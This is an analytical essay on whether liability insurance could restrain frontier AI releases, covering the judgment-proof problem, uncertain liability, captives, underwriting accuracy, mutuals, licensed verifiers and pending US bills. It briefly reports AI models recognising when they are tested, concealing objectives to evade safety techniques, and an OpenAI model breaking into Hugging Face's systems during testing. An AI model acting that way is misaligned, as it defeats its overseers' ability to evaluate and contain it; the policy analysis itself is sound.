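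Cyber insurance and AI insurance also differ in who is harmed. A company hit by ransomware loses days of business, and its insurer rarely covers the whole loss, so the company has good reason to listen to the insurer's advice. It has less reason when the harm falls on strangers, as with nuclear power stations or an AI system that gives people bad advice.

The advantage of having no opponent may not last either. Trout limits it to AI systems that aren't scheming against their developers, and some recent models already show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

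## Could underwriting restrain the release of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, which only a few companies can afford to train. People who want insurers to act as a check on these companies imagine a developer showing each new model to its insurer before release. If the insurer thinks the model is dangerous, it raises the premium, and the developer makes the model safer or delays the release.

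This works only if five things are true:

- If the model causes harm, the developer has to pay for it.
- The developer buys cover from an outsider, who loses money when that happens.
- The insurer can tell a safer release from a riskier one.
- The price or the conditions matter enough, and come early enough, to change the developer's decision.
- The insurer has enough capital to pay for the loss.

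Cyber insurers had trouble mainly because they couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones. With frontier AI, the other conditions needed for underwriting to restrain releases are at least as doubtful as insurers' ability to make that distinction.

### The judgment-proof problem

The usual case for making developers buy insurance starts from a problem that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm or insure against it.

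Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and its developer has only $10 billion to lose. Better security would halve that chance for $300 million a year. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $50 million a year, so a developer that counts only its own costs won't buy it.

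Now suppose the developer must also hold $20 billion of cover, and its insurer prices the risk perfectly. The premium is $200 million without the security and $100 million with it. The developer's total saving rises to $150 million, still half the cost of the security. The security would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $60 billion at stake.

The developer would not choose to buy this policy. A $100 billion disaster would bankrupt it with or without $20 billion of insurance, so all the insurance money would go to the victims and the developer would get nothing for its premium.

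These calculations assume strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that buys the security owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway. The security then saves the developer the whole 1% risk, or $300 million with the insurance, which is exactly what the security costs. That result depends on everyone knowing in advance that a court would consider a developer careless for going without the security.

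The largest developers have far more than $10 billion. Trout asks whether they could pay $20 billion in damages, which he considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and finds little sign that they couldn't. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus that the company published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. A developer with that much to lose should buy the security in the example without any insurer's encouragement. (Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left.)

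Insurance therefore does little to solve this problem for the largest companies. They can pay for a loss of up to $20 billion themselves, and nobody sells them cover beyond that. Weil is also right that the worst harms would far exceed what any AI company is worth, but private insurance can't fill that gap. Insurance could do much more for a smaller developer that releases a dangerous model. For the largest companies, Trout bases his case on other reasons for carelessness, including the race for market share.

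### Would the developer have to pay?

European law makes developers strictly liable when a defective model injures people or damages their property, but American courts haven't settled whether a model is a product at all. Neither system reliably covers purely financial losses, such as those from a market crash caused by AI trading agents.

Victims may also be unable to prove who was responsible. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write a program to exploit it, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when AI agents interact, because the cause would be so hard to establish. But he thinks developers could plausibly be liable for a large part of the damage from other AI disasters.

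Uncertain liability weakens these financial incentives. If courts would make the developer pay in only three disasters out of ten, the $150 million saving falls to $45 million. The insurer's discount shrinks too, because even a perfectly accurate premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay.

### What cover developers have

OpenAI's insurance cover is reportedly capped at roughly $300 million, according to CSIS. If an insurer priced such a policy perfectly, halving a 1% risk of a full payout would cut the premium by $1.5 million, and no developer would spend $300 million on security to earn that discount.

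Developers do buy ordinary general liability and cyber policies, which Trout describes as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. He reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI accidents seen so far, but he considers it almost certain that these policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If someone used a model to shut down a power grid, the developer's insurers could probably refuse to pay, so they have little reason to check whether the model could do it.

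Anthropic's largest known liability, a $1.5 billion settlement it agreed to in 2025 over pirated books, shows how little a rich developer depends on its insurers. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet. Insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), but it may have paid part. The sum was five times OpenAI's reported cover and about 1% of the cash Anthropic now holds. Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses however large they are.

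In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a broader warning that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are not forecasts, but they agree with what outside researchers have found about the market.

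A large company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurer it owns. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting one up. A captive can be a sensible way to save for future claims, but it is a poor check on its owner. If the captive charges $100 million more for a risky release, the money moves from one part of the company to another. A captive that buys reinsurance brings in an outsider, but only for the part of the loss the reinsurer covers.

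### Telling a safer release from a riskier one

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that underwriting can restrain the release of most frontier AI. They expect it to work for driverless cars, whose crashes are common and public. But there may never be many incidents in which AI helped with a chemical or biological attack. Insurers also have few technical experts of their own.

Weil replies that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact chance of a catastrophe, only a price at which it is willing to take the risk. Insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear power stations before they had a history of losses. For AI, he suggests basing the price on the computing power used to train a model, its test results, and how widely the developer deploys it. Models that are hard to evaluate would cost more to insure, which he calls a tax on opacity.

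His examples show that insurers can sell cover for a new risk. But to influence a release, an insurer has to know how much riskier one version is than another. An insurer that charged every satellite owner 10% of the satellite's value might have made money, but it gave nobody a reason to choose a safer rocket.

Imperfect tests weaken the developer's incentive to improve security. Suppose half of all releases carry a 1% risk and half carry 0.5%, and the insurer's tests classify 70% of them correctly. The average risk is 0.65% among releases that pass and 0.85% among those that fail, so $20 billion of cover costs $130 million after a pass and $170 million after a fail. A developer whose better security cuts its risk from 1% to 0.5% raises its chance of passing from 30% to 70%, which saves it an average of $16 million, compared with $100 million if the tests were perfect.

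The developer with $10 billion also saves $50 million on its own account, so the security is now worth $66 million to it. If courts would make it pay in only three disasters out of ten, that falls to about $20 million. The security costs $300 million and is worth $500 million to society.

The tests may also become less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its models as increasingly able to get around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warns that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An insurer with less information than the developer is unlikely to measure alignment better. A surcharge for opacity would still give developers a reason to share what they know, but it wouldn't uncover problems they haven't found themselves.

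### Whether the price is large enough and early enough

Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day, so $300 million of extra security would cost it less than two days' revenue. Delaying a model could cost far more. If a month's delay cost the company a tenth of its revenue for that month, it would lose about $560 million. The delay would save that much on $20 billion of cover, priced exactly to the risk, only if it reduced the annual chance of a disaster by 2.8 percentage points. The real cost of waiting would be lower, because the company would also spend less on computing, but few safety improvements could earn a discount of that size.

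Developers may think they have even more at stake. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to speed up its own AI research, and its prospectus claims that it will lose to rivals otherwise. A company that believes this won't delay a release to avoid a higher premium.

An insurer can also refuse cover altogether, which is a much stronger threat if the developer can't operate without it. At present, frontier developers can generally operate without insurance. That would change only if the law or important customers required it for the risks in question.

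The insurer also has to decide before the model is released. An annual policy that starts in January gives the insurer no say over a model released in June unless it requires the developer to ask first. Weil would have the insurer reassess the risk for major training runs and also when a developer publishes the weights of a model that it previously offered only as a service. That review has to happen before publication, because the developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded, and canceling the policy afterward wouldn't reduce the danger.

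Some harm also happens before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was still being tested. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a similar danger inside the company, where models write much of the code and do a growing share of the research, including safety research. An insurer would therefore need a say in how developers test and use their models internally, which developers would find much more intrusive than a review before release.

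### Losses larger than the insurer

Trout puts the largest property and liability policies in the low billions of dollars. A few companies combine several policies to reach the low tens of billions, but he is certain that none exceeds $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to support every house, car and factory they insure. Weil uses the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States to show how large an AI catastrophe might be.

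Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such disasters, because an insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital sells $20 billion of cover against the 1% risk. Its owners can lose only $5 billion, so a reckless insurer might charge $50 million instead of $200 million. The discount for halving the risk would then be $25 million instead of $100 million. Regulators make insurers hold enough capital to prevent this, but they need an estimate of the risk to set the amount.

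Weil and Trout both answer that preventing insurable losses also helps prevent uninsurable ones. Weil's examples are better protection against theft of the model, stronger containment during tests, and closer monitoring of what agents do. The Hugging Face break-in supports these examples, since a failure of containment could also cause something much worse. The argument is weaker for dangers that rarely cause small losses. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon may never prevent an ordinary claim, so an insurer that considers only its own losses has no reason to ask for it.

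For risks too large to insure, Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an incident does $50 million of damage, and a court finds that it had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe. The developer would owe another $1 billion. This would give developers a reason to care about disasters they could never pay for. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and these would be twenty times. Several states, including California and New York, also don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so any restraint would come from the courts rather than from underwriting.

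Trout has suggested that the government could insure what private companies can't and charge developers according to the risk. He acknowledges that the charge would be a tax on risk if it covered a disaster that left nobody alive to make a claim. The government could spend the money on safety, but it would have to set the price without an insurer's help.

### What delays releases, and who needs insurance more

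Anthropic's stated reasons for holding back a model have little to do with insurance. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company may delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations or monitoring show that the model needs more testing. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

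Anthropic's legal form may make it easier for the company to hold back a release. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its conduct affects. The directors can therefore consider harm that the company would never have to pay for, although the law doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

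Governments have restrained developers too. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic has told investors that its insurance may be inadequate, but it has continued with its plan to sell them shares.

Insurance matters more to deployers, the businesses that use AI in their own work, than to frontier developers. A developer can pay a large claim from its own funds, but a deployer such as a chain of dental clinics can't, and its landlord, lender and customers may all ask for proof of insurance.

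CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying it. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. The cutoff worked because the ports enforced their requirement. Businesses that buy AI services could likewise require developers to be insured, but a developer whose model is in high demand has more bargaining power than a shipowner with one cargo.

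Many deployers haven't yet had to decide whether to use AI without insurance, because they still have silent cover. If insurers widely exclude AI at renewal, some deployers will probably use less of it, and developers will sell less. That would restrain developers only indirectly, and an exclusion for all generative AI would apply equally to models from careful and careless developers. It would also have no effect on criminals, who don't need insurance to use a model.

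### What reformers propose

Each of the main proposals would repair some of the five conditions:

| Proposal | Main requirement | What it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | The largest developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual | Developers buy from an outsider with a strong reason to inspect them |
| Weil | Frontier developers carry liability insurance up to what private capital can pay | Developers buy cover, and the insurer can refuse it |
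| Hadfield and Clark | Developers pay for oversight by private regulators that the state licenses | Somebody examines the models |
| CSIS | Government collects incident data, licenses verifiers and promotes standards | Insurers know more about the risk |
| Schwarcz and Wolff | Companies report risks and incidents | Insurers and governments know more about the risk |

Trout's mandate would cover only catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would leave out routine accidents because customers and existing insurance already give developers reasons to prevent them. He wants the mandate to lead the few largest developers to form a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. It would bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them. In a mutual of five equal members, a $20 billion disaster at one would cost the other four a combined $16 billion, so members would have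 good reason to watch one another.

The best objection to a mutual owned by AI developers is that its members would be fierce rivals. To judge a release, the mutual's inspectors would need to see unreleased models and know when the company planned to launch them. American power companies could share such details fairly freely when they founded their nuclear mutual in 1980, because most had a local monopoly. AI developers might refuse, or they might quietly agree to judge one another's releases leniently. Independent inspectors could keep each developer's secrets from the other members, but they would still work for an insurer that the members owned.

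Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover, check that insurers were solvent, and leave judgments about safety to the insurers, who would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. He argues that officials would not need to know which models are safe. But he also wants the minimum to vary with the circumstances, so someone in government would have to decide how much harm each activity could do. A flat amount would avoid that difficulty, but it would treat a modest upgrade like a dangerous new model. Schwarcz and Wolff raise a more basic objection, that insurers may respond to wider liability by helping developers avoid lawsuits without making their models safer.

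Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for licensed verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The state would define the results it wanted, and these private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. A verifier needs no capital to pay claims, so it can examine a model for dangers that no insurer could afford to cover. But the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Some versions of the proposal also protect certified developers from lawsuits, and Weil objects that developers would then do only what certification requires.

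CSIS considers its proposed incident database the cheapest of its recommendations and the one the others depend on. The database would copy the American aviation system that lets pilots report mistakes confidentially. It would probably help insurers price ordinary errors by AI agents. It would do much less to restrain frontier releases, because the worst disasters haven't happened and won't appear in the data. CSIS also wants insurance mainly to speed up the adoption of AI rather than to restrain releases, and would consider a scheme like the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology.

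Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies to report than increase their liability. Reports alone don't stop a release, and they concede that regulators find it as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require. But reporting costs little compared with a $200 million premium, and it would help any of the other schemes work.

### Crowding out public rules and protecting large firms

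Trout himself discusses the objection that an insurance mandate could crowd out direct regulation. Legislators might require insurance, consider the problem solved, and never write safety rules. The best evidence for this worry is the long delay in requiring reports of cyber incidents, which Schwarcz and Wolff blame partly on officials' faith in insurers.

Insurance does not always take the place of regulation. Nuclear plants were insured, and the federal regulator still became stricter after Three Mile Island. But that regulator already existed, with its own engineers and the power to close a plant. The United States has no comparable body for AI, so an insurance mandate might well take the place of one. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring incident reports in the same law, because the reports would show whether insurance was working.

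A mandate could also protect the largest developers from competition. Suppose every frontier developer had to hold $20 billion of cover, at a premium of $200 million a year. Anthropic would earn that in little more than a day, but a newcomer with $400 million of annual revenue would have to spend half its revenue on the premium. Weil responds that a company that can't afford to insure its risks should slow down or change direction.

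That is a good answer if the premium reflects how dangerous the company is. But underwriters also charge for what they don't know, and they know least about newcomers, so a careful start-up could pay more than a careless large company with a long record. If the law allowed captives, only large companies could afford to use them to avoid outside insurers altogether. Trout's proposed ban on pure captives would at least remove that advantage.

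Exempting small developers from compulsory insurance would solve the competition problem but defeat much of the purpose, because they are the companies most likely to be unable to pay the damages they owe.

### Bills and state laws

American law has so far moved further towards reporting and verification than towards compulsory insurance. California's SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024, relied heavily on liability. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. That limit applies to the state's fines, and victims can still sue.

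Connecticut's pilot scheme for private verifiers will affect liability more directly, because a certificate will help a company defend itself in court. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the same approach, according to Weil.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 would have required audits by licensed verifiers. Weil thinks a simple amendment could have added an insurance requirement. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it passed, insurers of frontier developers would have a much larger liability to price. Neither bill had become law by early December.

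The politics may soon change. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

In 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047 and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they actually caused, favouring liability over early enforcement. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes principles for AI legislation, and Stanton reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers withhold it when they see warning signs, either by choice or because a rule requires it. A law could impose that requirement directly. An insurer could make it a condition of coverage,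 but a developer with $131 billion would have to want the insurance or be legally required to have it.
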